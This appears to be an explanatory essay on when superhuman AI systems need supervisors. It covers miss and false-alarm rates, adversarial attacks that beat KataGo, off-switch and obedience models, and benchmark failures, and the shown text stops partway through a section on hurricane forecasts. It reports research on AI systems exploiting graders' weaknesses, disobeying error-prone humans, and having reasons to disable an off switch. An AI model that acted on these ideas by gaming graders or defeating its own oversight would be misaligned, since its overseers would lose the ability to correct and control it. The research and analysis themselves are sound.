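# Supervising superhuman AI systems: when it is needed and how often supervisors may fail

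## Supervision of AI systems and the ways it can fail

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it performs better on average than the best human experts. Such a system can still make rare, elementary mistakes. Computer programs for the board game Go beat every professional, yet an amateur who knows their weakness can beat them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a strategy that draws the programs into serious blunders and that people can play without a computer's help. Losing a game does no harm, but AI systems also read medical scans, approve payments and write software, where similar blunders can lose money or kill people. It is therefore a practical question whether a system that outperforms every expert still needs a supervisor, and how good that supervisor has to be.

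Supervision, more commonly called oversight, means checking a system's work or actions with the power to correct them, stop them or escalate (pass the matter to someone with more authority or knowledge). Most of the literature is about human supervisors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. The supervisor can also be a fixed program, another AI system, or some combination of these with a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, notes that leading developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI internally, and that their staff may struggle to verify the arrangement.

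### Supervision and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) also uses "supervision" as the general term, but divides it into control and oversight. Control happens before or during operation and prevents failures, for example through a limit written into the software or a requirement that a person approve a step before it goes ahead. Oversight in this narrower sense mostly happens after the fact, or as part of management and policy. It finds failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid future ones, as audits and accident reports do. Oversight meant to prevent harm has to trigger some form of control, because detecting a problem doesn't stop it.

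The line between oversight and control depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system, as Manheim and Homewood acknowledge. An inspector at the end of an automated production line oversees the machines, but is also a control within the larger system of machines and inspector together. The EU's AI Act uses the terms differently and includes a stop button under "human oversight", though it is control by Manheim and Homewood's definition. Their distinction is still useful, because a firm that audits its system every quarter has not stopped any of that quarter's failures.

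### Before, during and after an action

A supervisor can approve an action before the system carries it out, monitor the system with the power to stop it, or review the work afterwards. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is difficult to choose between these, using the example of an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking its own actions. The agent handles a research leader's mail, sorting messages, drafting replies and declining meetings, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every item, she is more or less doing her own mail again. If she reviews the general pattern once a month, a reply that revealed a colleague's unpublished results may have gone out weeks earlier.

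Requiring approval before an action gives the most protection, because the action has had no effect yet, but it also takes the most time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore recommends confirmation before high-impact actions and proposes that the agent keep working while it waits. If a payment needs approval, for example, the agent continues with every part of its plan that does not depend on the payment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes asking for approval after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control".

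Monitoring lets the system run at its own pace, so it works only if the supervisor can react before harm occurs. Manheim and Homewood compare the time to harm with the time the supervisor needs to understand and react. Fuel injection in a car engine happens far too fast for a person to supervise, so engineers set limits in advance and a program enforces them. This requires engineers to know in advance every situation in which the limits must hold, which is realistic for a fuel pump but much less so for a general-purpose agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, and adds that stop switches and rollbacks may not help after an agent has taken an irreversible action.

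Review after the fact is suited to harm that can be undone. For example, a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment if it discovers the fraud soon enough. When the harm cannot be undone, review can only help prevent similar harm in later cases.

Baum and colleagues conclude that people should do more of the work in advance by writing down the rules, limits and escalation conditions the agent operates under, and should then inspect the results and revise the rules. They take this from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise automated machinery, in which the supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes and learns. Some of this is already common practice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, lists setting constraints and drafting a plan with the agent alongside monitoring and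 later review.

The case against checking every action is strong for a human supervisor, whose time is scarce, but weaker for an AI supervisor, which could read every outgoing reply without taking any of the research leader's time. The AI supervisor might still miss bad replies.

### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs usable evidence and enough time, competence and authority. These overlap a good deal, and a serious lack of any one can make the others useless.

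According to Gaube and colleagues, a supervisor has evidence only if the relevant signs are available and the supervisor notices them and interprets them correctly. Each of these steps can fail separately. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an AI system that changes the code of a large program. An engineer can see every changed line as it appears and still not know what the change will do, because even the program's own developers often don't know either. Automated tests may provide better evidence in this case than a person watching the screen.

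Lack of time can keep supervisors from understanding a problem or acting on it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and that an override button that works only for a split second hardly gives the supervisor any power to intervene. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, addresses time pressure through working conditions in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026): a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during supervision.

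Sterz and colleagues ask only that the supervisor know enough to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it, so a competent supervisor need not be as good as the system. For example, recognising a blunder by one of the Go programs takes much less skill than playing at its level. A weaker player may still miss blunders, because some mistakes look like deep play to anyone below the program's standard.

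Supervision can fail when supervisors lack authority, as an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) shows. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so it could not have directly corrected a grade even if it had noticed a problem. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for such cases, and also for a broken stop button.

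Sterz and colleagues define an effective supervisor as one with causal power, sufficient knowledge of the situation (which they call epistemic access), self-control and fitting intentions. Most of the failures described above come from lacking one of the first two. Supervisors can lose self-control when the job, such as watching a fleet of driverless vehicles, is so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention. A hiring manager's intentions can be compromised when they have to guard against unfair rejections but are also under pressure to invite only the top-ranked candidates. Sterz and colleagues write about people, but an AI supervisor whose training rewarded it for approving work would fail for much the same reason as the hiring manager.

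European law contains a similar list. In the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to enable supervisors to understand a system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose supervisors with "the necessary competence, training and authority". According to the National Law Review, these duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment. Neither article specifies how many mistakes a supervisor may miss. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and likewise leave open how much is enough.

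### The four outcomes of a check

An answer to that question needs rates, and the rates come from a simple classification. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, approach supervision through signal detection, the theory of how well an observer can tell a signal from background noise. In the simplest version, each decision of the system is either correct or a harmful mistake, and the supervisor either intervenes or lets it pass. Three quantities then describe the whole arrangement:

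- p, the mistake rate, is the probability that one decision of the system is a harmful mistake.
- m, the miss rate, is the share of harmful mistakes that the supervisor lets through.
- f, the false alarm rate, is the share of correct decisions that the supervisor wrongly stops or changes.

Each cell of the table gives an outcome and its share of all decisions.

| | Supervisor intervenes | Supervisor lets it pass |
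|---|---|---|
| Harmful mistake | Mistake caught: p × (1 − m) | Mistake missed: p × m |
| Correct decision | False alarm: (1 − p) × f | Correct pass: (1 − p) × (1 − f) |

Neither m nor f is very informative without the other, because a supervisor needs no skill to make one of them zero. It can stop everything and never miss a mistake, or approve everything and never raise a false alarm.

A mistake also counts as missed, for the purpose of m, if the supervisor notices it too late to do anything about it. Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure that accounts for this: coverage × detection × remediation. Suppose a supervisor sees half of a system's actions, notices 90% of the mistakes among them, and stops or repairs 80% of those it notices. The product is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the miss rate is 64%, whereas testing detection alone would give 10%.

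### Residual risk

Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after supervision. For n decisions, with an average harm L for each missed mistake, the basic formula is

residual risk = n × p × m × L

For example, a system that makes 1,000,000 decisions a year with p = 1 in 10,000 makes an average of 100 harmful mistakes a year. With m = 10%, the supervisor catches 90 of them and misses 10. The residual risk is €500 a year if each missed mistake spoils a document that costs €50 to redo, or 10 deaths a year if each one kills a patient.

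The formula leaves out the burden of false alarms, which can be considerable. If the same supervisor has a false alarm rate of 1%, it wrongly stops or changes 9,999 correct decisions a year, about 111 for every mistake it catches. This happens because p is so small, and it would happen even with quite a good supervisor. It also makes some popular measures hard to interpret. The EDPS checklist suggests both the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides as indicators. The detection rate corresponds to 1 − m if "detected" also means corrected. But more than 99% of the overrides in this example would be false alarms, so a high override frequency would be almost useless as a measure of safety.

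L must be the average harm of the mistakes that get through, which may differ from the average over all mistakes. Suppose that 90 of the year's 100 mistakes are slips that cost €100 each and the other ten cost €100,000 each, and that the supervisor catches every slip and none of the costly ones. The miss rate is still 10%. Using the average harm of all 100 mistakes in the formula would give an expected loss of about €101,000, but the true loss is €1,000,000. A miss rate measured on common, easy mistakes can therefore be badly misleading about rare, severe ones.

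A supervisor's failure rate alone therefore doesn't determine how many mistakes get through, because that also depends on how often the system errs. Suppose two systems each make a million decisions a year. The first errs once in a hundred decisions and its supervisor misses 1% of the mistakes, so 100 get through each year. The second errs once in a million decisions and its supervisor misses half the mistakes, so on average one gets through every two years. The second supervisor's failure rate is fifty times higher, but 1/200 as many mistakes get through. If L is small enough, it hardly matters who supervises, or whether anyone does. Manheim and Homewood think a text adventure game with an AI narrator arguably needs no supervision of its own, though they warn that developers find it easy to call a product harmless without much thought. When L is large, deciding how much residual risk to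 tolerate requires a standard of acceptable risk, which the formula doesn't provide.

Since p and m enter the formula in the same way, halving the system's mistake rate does as much good as halving the supervisor's miss rate, other things being equal, and it brings no extra false alarms. The EDPS holds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a faulty design, and that nobody should put it into service until its makers have dealt with the risks. However, a low p describes the system only on the mix of inputs used to measure it, and an opponent who knows a Go program's weakness can choose inputs that exploit it.

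## Superhuman skill and mistakes an amateur can see

"Superhuman" refers to average performance. A Go program is called superhuman if it wins most of its games against the best players, and those games are a sample of the positions that strong players tend to reach. A long record of wins is very little evidence of worst-case performance, which is how the program does on the positions it plays worst.

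A program's mistake rate p can be much higher against an opponent who exploits its weaknesses than in ordinary games. Suppose one game in 100,000 reaches a type of position in which the program blunders 90% of the time, and that it never blunders anywhere else. Over ordinary games, p is 0.00001 × 0.9, or 9 in a million. An opponent who can create that type of position in every game raises p to 90% without any change to the program.

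The worst case is a harsh standard if taken literally. Go has about 10^172 possible positions and nobody can compute perfect play, so every program and every person misplays some of them. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) uses more forgiving standards. One is that no opponent can make the program commit a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. Another is that an opponent should need a lot of computation to find a winning strategy. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began to attack it in 2022, met neither standard.

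### How an opponent program beat KataGo

KataGo uses a neural network to propose moves and estimate the chance of winning, and a search to play out possible continuations before each move. More search makes it stronger. It learned by playing against itself. An idealised form of self-play provably removes weaknesses, but in practice an opponent with the same weakness may never exploit it.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program in much the same way as KataGo, with two changes. It played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games, and it learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but could not see the numbers inside it. The program started from random play and would have lost every game against a strong opponent, so the team first set it against early versions of KataGo.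 Each time its win rate passed a threshold, they moved it to a later version or one with more search.

The first weakness the opponent program found was that KataGo passed too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the computer rules used in KataGo's training leave stones on the board unless they are certain to be dead. The opponent program secured one corner, scattered a few stones across KataGo's territory and passed. KataGo passed as well and lost on the count, although human players would have agreed that it had won. This happened in 247 of 250 sampled games against KataGo without search, and each time KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% after its last move. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players doubted this was a real defeat, because the strategy works only under computer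 rules. The team easily fixed the weakness by adding a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while the outcome can still change, and the opponent program lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The team then repeated the training against the patched KataGo and found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new opponent program places a small group that looks dead in one quarter of the board, lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones, and then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misjudges such rings so badly that it typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In a position from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring without affecting who is ahead or which move is best, but it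 dramatically changes many KataGo versions' evaluations.

The table gives the results of this second attack at three strengths.

| Positions KataGo searches per move | KataGo's approximate strength | Games | Opponent program's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Top-100 European player | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Much stronger than the best humans | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 10 million | Far beyond the best humans | 50 | 72% |

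Only the last two rows concern a superhuman system. The 72% comes from 50 games, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 84%. More search clearly helps, but searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost and let it search a billion positions in each, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

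The opponent program beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is not good at Go. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked at about a novice's level on a public server. Its wins against KataGo therefore cannot be explained by greater overall skill.

Other programs share the weakness to some degree. The opponent program won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (4%) without having trained against either. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. Human play gives better evidence that the weakness is shared. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, studied the opponent program's games and then beat both KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help. On the public server, he won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked bot, a version of KataGo that others had set up. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones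 at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

Gleave and colleagues call Pelrine an amateur, while Wang and colleagues call him a Go expert. He is a strong player but not a professional. His wins show that a person far below KataGo's level can beat it with the right strategy, but not that just anyone can.

### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions with such rings. The original opponent program soon lost nearly every game against the new versions. After Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move.

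Tseng and colleagues tested a longer course of this defence and two other defences by training new opponents against each defended program. They let the defended programs search an ample 65,536 positions per move.

Wu's own defence had by then run for well over a year, with more ring positions added as players found them. A new opponent still won 56% of games against the KataGo of May 2024. For the second defence, the researchers alternated nine times between training an opponent and training KataGo to resist it. The last opponent won 42% of games, having used about a quarter of the computation that went into the defended program. The third defence replaced the type of neural network, on the theory that KataGo's network judges groups too locally. The researchers built a program of about top human strength on a vision transformer, a different design, and it lost 78% of games to a new opponent.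 The network type is therefore not the cause, and the researchers suspect self-play. (The three win rates come from different opponents and programs of different strength, so they don't rank the defences.)

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with a larger ring or a smaller group inside it. Human players see little difference between these versions and find them about equally easy to defend against. A person who understands the danger recognises it at any size, whereas KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings. One opponent also found a different kind of attack, which makes KataGo give away two stones for nothing. That opponent won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo with modest search, but the attack worked less well against deeper search.

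The defences gave some protection. One newly trained opponent won 81% of games against the program that had been through nine rounds when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. But finding the attacks in their nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as the defence. It is also unclear when to stop looking, because a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was not good enough.

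### Four kinds of mistake

The KataGo games contain mistakes that differ in who can see them and when. It is useful to separate four kinds:

- Mistakes visible to an amateur at once. In the game that Wang and colleagues analyse most closely, KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189, and they think that someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving move. (This is the judgement of the team's own strong player, not the result of a test with beginners.)
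- Mistakes visible only in hindsight. A spectator who has never heard of the ring attack sees nothing wrong at move 189, and understands the mistake when the stones come off the board.
- Mistakes visible only to experts. To study how much search KataGo needed, the team had to find the last move at which it could still have won each game. They gave this job to an expert, who chose the positions by hand.
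- Mistakes visible to nobody yet. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a training partner since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited either weakness before they did.

How a mistake is classified depends as much on what people know as on the mistake itself, so its classification can change even if the system doesn't. Nobody is known to have exploited KataGo's misjudgement of rings before 2022, but by July 2023 anyone could learn to do so from a video.

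An amateur-visible mistake is one that a person with basic knowledge would recognise if shown it. But a supervisor has to find the critical move unaided, among a couple of hundred others, while there is still time to act. To measure how much time there is, Wang and colleagues took 25 lost games at each of two levels of search and counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture of the ring. The average was about six moves with modest search and about eight with a search of 10 million positions. A supervisor who notices the problem only when the ring is captured is that many moves late, which counts as a miss. KataGo's own estimate of its chance of winning would not have helped as a warning, since it was near 99% when the supervisor needed to act.

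### General-purpose models

It is unclear how far the Go results generalise. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust system, because the programs are so much better than people and an attacker can only place a stone or pass. Both could be right. Tests published in 2026 give some evidence about general-purpose models, though much of it concerns a slightly different problem.

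*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a test with 17 kinds of visual task that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as following a rope through its crossings or counting separate patches of grassland. On 85 pictures, three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per picture. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 10.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which topped most rankings for reasoning and coding at the time, solved 3.5%. More reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, while the cost per picture increased nearly a hundredfold.

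Some tasks involved naming the places where two pictures differ, which is close to a supervisor's work. At its three highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference and reported no false ones, the same result as an inspector who approves everything.

When Zhang and colleagues let the models write and run their own image-processing code, Fable 5 reached 50.6%. Several of the remaining errors were easy to see. In one maze, an agent's code misclassified a shadowed hedge as a path. The agent drew the resulting route over the picture and submitted it, although the drawing clearly showed the route going through the hedge.

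Newer models have done better on a different test, but are still well behind people. The Russian news report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026) describes the test, by Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian. It has 522 questions about photographs and video clips that people answer by intuition, such as whether a car will fit through the gap between two parked cars. People scored 93.1%, while the best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. The report attributes 94% of the models' errors to failing to notice something in the picture rather than reasoning badly about it. The same model outperformed people on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, where it needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, though it used software that OpenAI had adapted to its own model.

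The visual tests differ from the KataGo result. A model that fails nine visual tasks out of ten is bad at them on average, so it isn't superhuman at those tasks and there is no gap between its average and its worst case to explain. The tests are still relevant, because whether a model is superhuman depends on how narrowly the task is defined. A model might classify standard medical scans better than any radiologist and still be worse than a layperson at following one blood vessel across the picture. If the job includes both, the model's high average on the first task doesn't show how well it will do the second.

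*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) is closer to the KataGo case, because the models tested have very high average scores. The exam has 544 elementary questions in families of four close variants. One question, for example, asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). When one success in several tries was enough, they scored 100%. So these models could solve every family of questions, but sometimes failed. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

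A mistake rate of 2% to 4% on such questions would be serious in long tasks. If an agent must complete a hundred elementary steps and has an independent 3% chance of getting each one wrong, it has a 95% chance of making at least one mistake. But Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The exam therefore gives good evidence about models' consistency on questions known to cause trouble, but little about how often they fail at elementary questions in general.

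### Whether such failures are rare, provoked and patchable

One could accept these results and still think they matter little in practice. The ring positions rarely occur in games between people, so the flaw did KataGo's users no harm for three years. Finding it took a deliberate attack that used the equivalent of about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Known failures also tend to disappear, so on this view a system that is already better than the experts needs only a little more patching. A one-line rule ended the passing trick, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports "significant progress" by leading models on the exam over six months. The research group Epoch AI tests whether models can spot errors in half-assembled furniture from a photograph and the manual. According to IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺*, the best score rose from 28%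 in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026.

But the failures are rare only in the ordinary mix of inputs, and an opponent can choose other inputs. The effort of developing the attack isn't much of a barrier either, since only the first attacker has to make it. Pelrine learned the attack just from records of the opponent program's games, and later players could simply copy him. Weaknesses can also be exploited without a malicious opponent. Gleave and colleagues point out that when one AI system grades another during training, the system in training earns a higher grade by exploiting the grader's weaknesses, so the training process can search for them.

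The failures on Humanity's First Exam also happened without an attacker. Nobody used a particular model's weights to design the picture of the coffee mugs, and a user could easily have asked the same question. This weakens the claim that such failures have to be provoked, although the way Kelly and colleagues selected their questions means that the failures could still be rare.

Nearly every known failure can be patched, which is the stronger part of the objection, but nobody knows how many failures are left. KataGo is one of the most closely studied programs of its kind, and researchers have found at least three separate weaknesses in it: the early pass, the ring and the gift of two stones. They found each by training a program to look for it, after years of ordinary use had revealed none of them. A patch brings the old attack's success rate close to zero but gives little information about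 what other attacks would work.

How much this matters depends on who sends the system its inputs. If nobody gains from tricking it and its work resembles the cases its developers tested, the objection mostly succeeds and the measured average is a reasonable guide. A system that approves payments is much more vulnerable, because a fraudster who finds one weakness can use it repeatedly until someone fixes it. The attack on KataGo was public and its developer started on a fix at once, but the original opponent program's win rate still took about six months to fall to almost nothing.

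## Whether a system better than its supervisor should be supervised

A superhuman system that sometimes blunders might still do better without a supervisor. Someone who is worse at the task could catch a few of the blunders and spoil many good decisions along the way. The argument for supervision therefore needs four premises:

1. The system makes harmful mistakes.
2. The supervisor would catch some of them.
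3. The supervisor's false alarms would not do more harm than its catches do good.
4. The remaining benefit is worth the cost of checking.

None of these premises requires the supervisor to be as good as the system. The premise that the system makes harmful mistakes is easy to satisfy, since a system can beat every expert on average and still fail badly on some inputs. A weaker supervisor would quite plausibly catch some of these mistakes, because checking is often easier than doing the work and the supervisor may know something the system doesn't. Whether the benefit of catching them outweighs the false alarms and the resources spent on checking is a quantitative question.

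### When supervision pays

Let c be the cost of a false alarm and r the cost of reviewing one decision. As before, p is the system's mistake rate, m the supervisor's miss rate, f the false alarm rate and L the average harm of a mistake.

Without a supervisor, the expected harm per decision is pL. With one, it is pmL from missed mistakes, plus (1 − p)fc from false alarms, plus r for the review. Supervision pays if the second total is smaller than the first, which gives the condition

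p(1 − m)L > (1 − p)fc + r

The left side is the harm the supervisor prevents, and the right side is the cost of supervision. Suppose that a supervisor misses 60% of mistakes and wrongly stops 1% of correct decisions, that each false alarm costs €100, and that each review costs €2. The table gives the result for three systems.

| Mistake rate p | Harm per mistake L | Harm prevented per decision | Cost of supervision per decision | Does it pay? |
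|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | €10,000 | €4 | about €3 | Yes |
| 0.0005 | €10,000 | €2 | about €3 | No |
| 0.0005 | €1,000,000 | €200 | about €3 | Yes |

With L at €10,000, the break-even mistake rate is about 0.00075, or one mistake in 1,300 decisions. So a system can become good enough that a given supervisor is no longer worth having, but how good depends on the stakes. With L at €1,000,000, the same supervisor pays for itself until the system makes fewer than about one mistake in 130,000 decisions.

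The numbers are invented, and measured miss rates for people or AI supervisors could replace them. Cheaper reviews would lower the break-even rate, but not to zero. If an AI supervisor with the same m and f cost nothing to run, the rate would fall from 0.00075 to 0.00025, and the remaining cost would come entirely from false alarms.

The condition assumes that catching a mistake prevents all of its harm, which is optimistic if the supervisor notices the problem but chooses a poor remedy. If the supervisor is better at catching minor mistakes than serious ones, L should be the average harm of the mistakes the supervisor catches.

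### The harm done by a weaker supervisor

In the first row of the table, only about one objection in 26 is correct. The other 25 stop correct decisions. Supervision is still worthwhile because a mistake does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm.

This would be reasonable if an objection only delayed a payment by an hour, but overriding a correct decision is sometimes as harmful as letting a wrong one through. If c were also €10,000, the supervisor in the first row would do far more harm than good. Even if reviews were free, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to below 0.04% for it to do more good than harm.

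Suppose a system misdiagnoses 1% of patients and a doctor misdiagnoses 5%. If the doctor replaces the system's diagnosis with her own whenever they disagree, the final diagnosis is always hers, so 5% of patients get a wrong one instead of the 1% who would if she never intervened. She can improve on the system only by overriding it selectively, or by treating a disagreement as a reason to order another test.

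What a supervisor does after objecting therefore matters a great deal. A supervisor weaker than the system may be useful if they can only pause a decision and ask for a second look, but dangerous if they can substitute their own judgement. In an emergency, though, even a pause may lead to someone's death.

### Two models of obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) formalizes the case against deferring to a weaker supervisor. In its model, a person orders a robot to take a particular action at each step, and the robot decides whether to comply. Both have the same goal, but only the person knows exactly what it is. The robot learns about the goal from the orders, which are sometimes mistaken.

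A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person's orders. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that infers the person's preferences as well as possible and acts on them does, on average, at least as well as an obedient one at every step. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person never errs. The more error-prone the person is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying. But it learns more slowly from such a person, because the orders are less informative.

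The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of what people might want. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose models left out some features the person cared about. These robots disobeyed too often, and some did worse than if they had followed orders. Similarly, if a mail agent's model of its user leaves out confidentiality, the agent may interpret her refusal to send a polite, accurate reply as a mistake and send it anyway.

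Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each order, taken alone, would have led it to choose the same action. If many would not have, the robot's model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features erred towards obedience and did much better than robots whose models were missing features. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

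The person in this model gives an order at every step, like the doctor who always substitutes her own diagnosis. A supervisor who can only veto interferes less. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study when a robot with such a supervisor has a reason to leave its off switch working. The robot has an action in mind but is unsure how much it is worth to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

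Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 10% chance that it is worth −50. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. Waiting for a human who always decides correctly is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, because the human blocks the action if it is harmful and allows it otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a human is never worse than acting, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

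If the human decides wrongly 20% of the time, waiting is still worth 6.2. At 40% it is worth only 3.4, and the robot does better by going ahead without asking. The break-even error rate is about 36%, which follows from the earlier condition for supervision with free reviews, p = 0.1, L = 50, c = 10, and both m and f equal to the human's error rate.

In the paper's own version, the human errs more often when less is at stake, and the robot's belief about the action's value U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's incentive to wait is then

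Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and its slope π′(U) measures how strongly the human's decision responds to that value. C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The incentive is strong if the robot is uncertain and the human responds well to good and bad actions, and weak or negative if the robot is confident and the human errs a lot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, on the grounds that the original assumptions about both are typically unrealistic.

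The p that determines whether the robot waits is its own estimate, which may be much too low even if the robot is superhuman. KataGo put its chance of winning above 99% in games it was about to lose, and a robot that overconfident would have little incentive to wait. A system's confidence is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether it needs a supervisor. Designers can't solve this by making the system as uncertain as possible, because it would then be much less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the system can choose from.

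Both models also assume that the robot is trying to serve the human, which is one thing a supervisor might want to check. In the off-switch model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If it had other sources, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

### Experts who marked correct answers wrong

A test of AI agents in theoretical physics shows how a check by experts can go wrong. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. (The researchers ran each agent only once, and 49 out of 50 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 89% to almost 100%.)

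At first the model appeared to have made several more errors. When the researchers looked more closely and consulted the specialists, they found that in each case the specialists' own solution contained a subtle mistake and the model's answer was right. If the specialists had been able to overrule the model, they would have replaced correct results with incorrect ones.

But the disagreements did some good, because they led the specialists to correct their solutions. Nobody would have found those mistakes if the model's answer had gone unchecked or if the specialists' answer had automatically prevailed. The one remaining failure was a problem that asked for the equation behind a given curve. No agent solved it, and Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution involves some play on the question's wording.

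A much weaker supervisor could have seen some of the failures. In one problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used starting data from a related paper instead of the data given in the question. Chandra and colleagues call the model's errors subtle, but someone who could not do the calculation might still have caught this one by comparing the two sets of data. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra wrongly rejected two problems as impossible. A supervisor who knew no physics could see that the answers were missing, but would need some physics to know that the problems could be solved.

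The test also shows how expensive a thorough check can be. Suppose redoing a calculation takes an expert one day and costs €500, the expert never errs, and the system gets 2% of calculations wrong. Redoing every calculation is then worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than €25,000 of harm. Cheaper checks, such as comparing the input data with the question, would be worthwhile even if a wrong answer did much less harm.

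### Hurricane forecasts

An AI model outperforms the official hurricane forecasts on an important measure, but people still make the final decisions. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts the track and strength of each storm every six hours. Its forecasters have used AI models since 2025, including one from Google DeepMind, and combine them with physics-based models of the atmosphere.

By early September 2026, DeepMind's average track error for the season was smaller than the official forecasts', by as much as 30% at five days ahead, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In the 2025 season, DeepMind was only slightly better in the Atlantic, and only up to three days ahead, according to the center's review of that season, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). For storm strength, the 2026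 official forecasts were about as good as DeepMind's.

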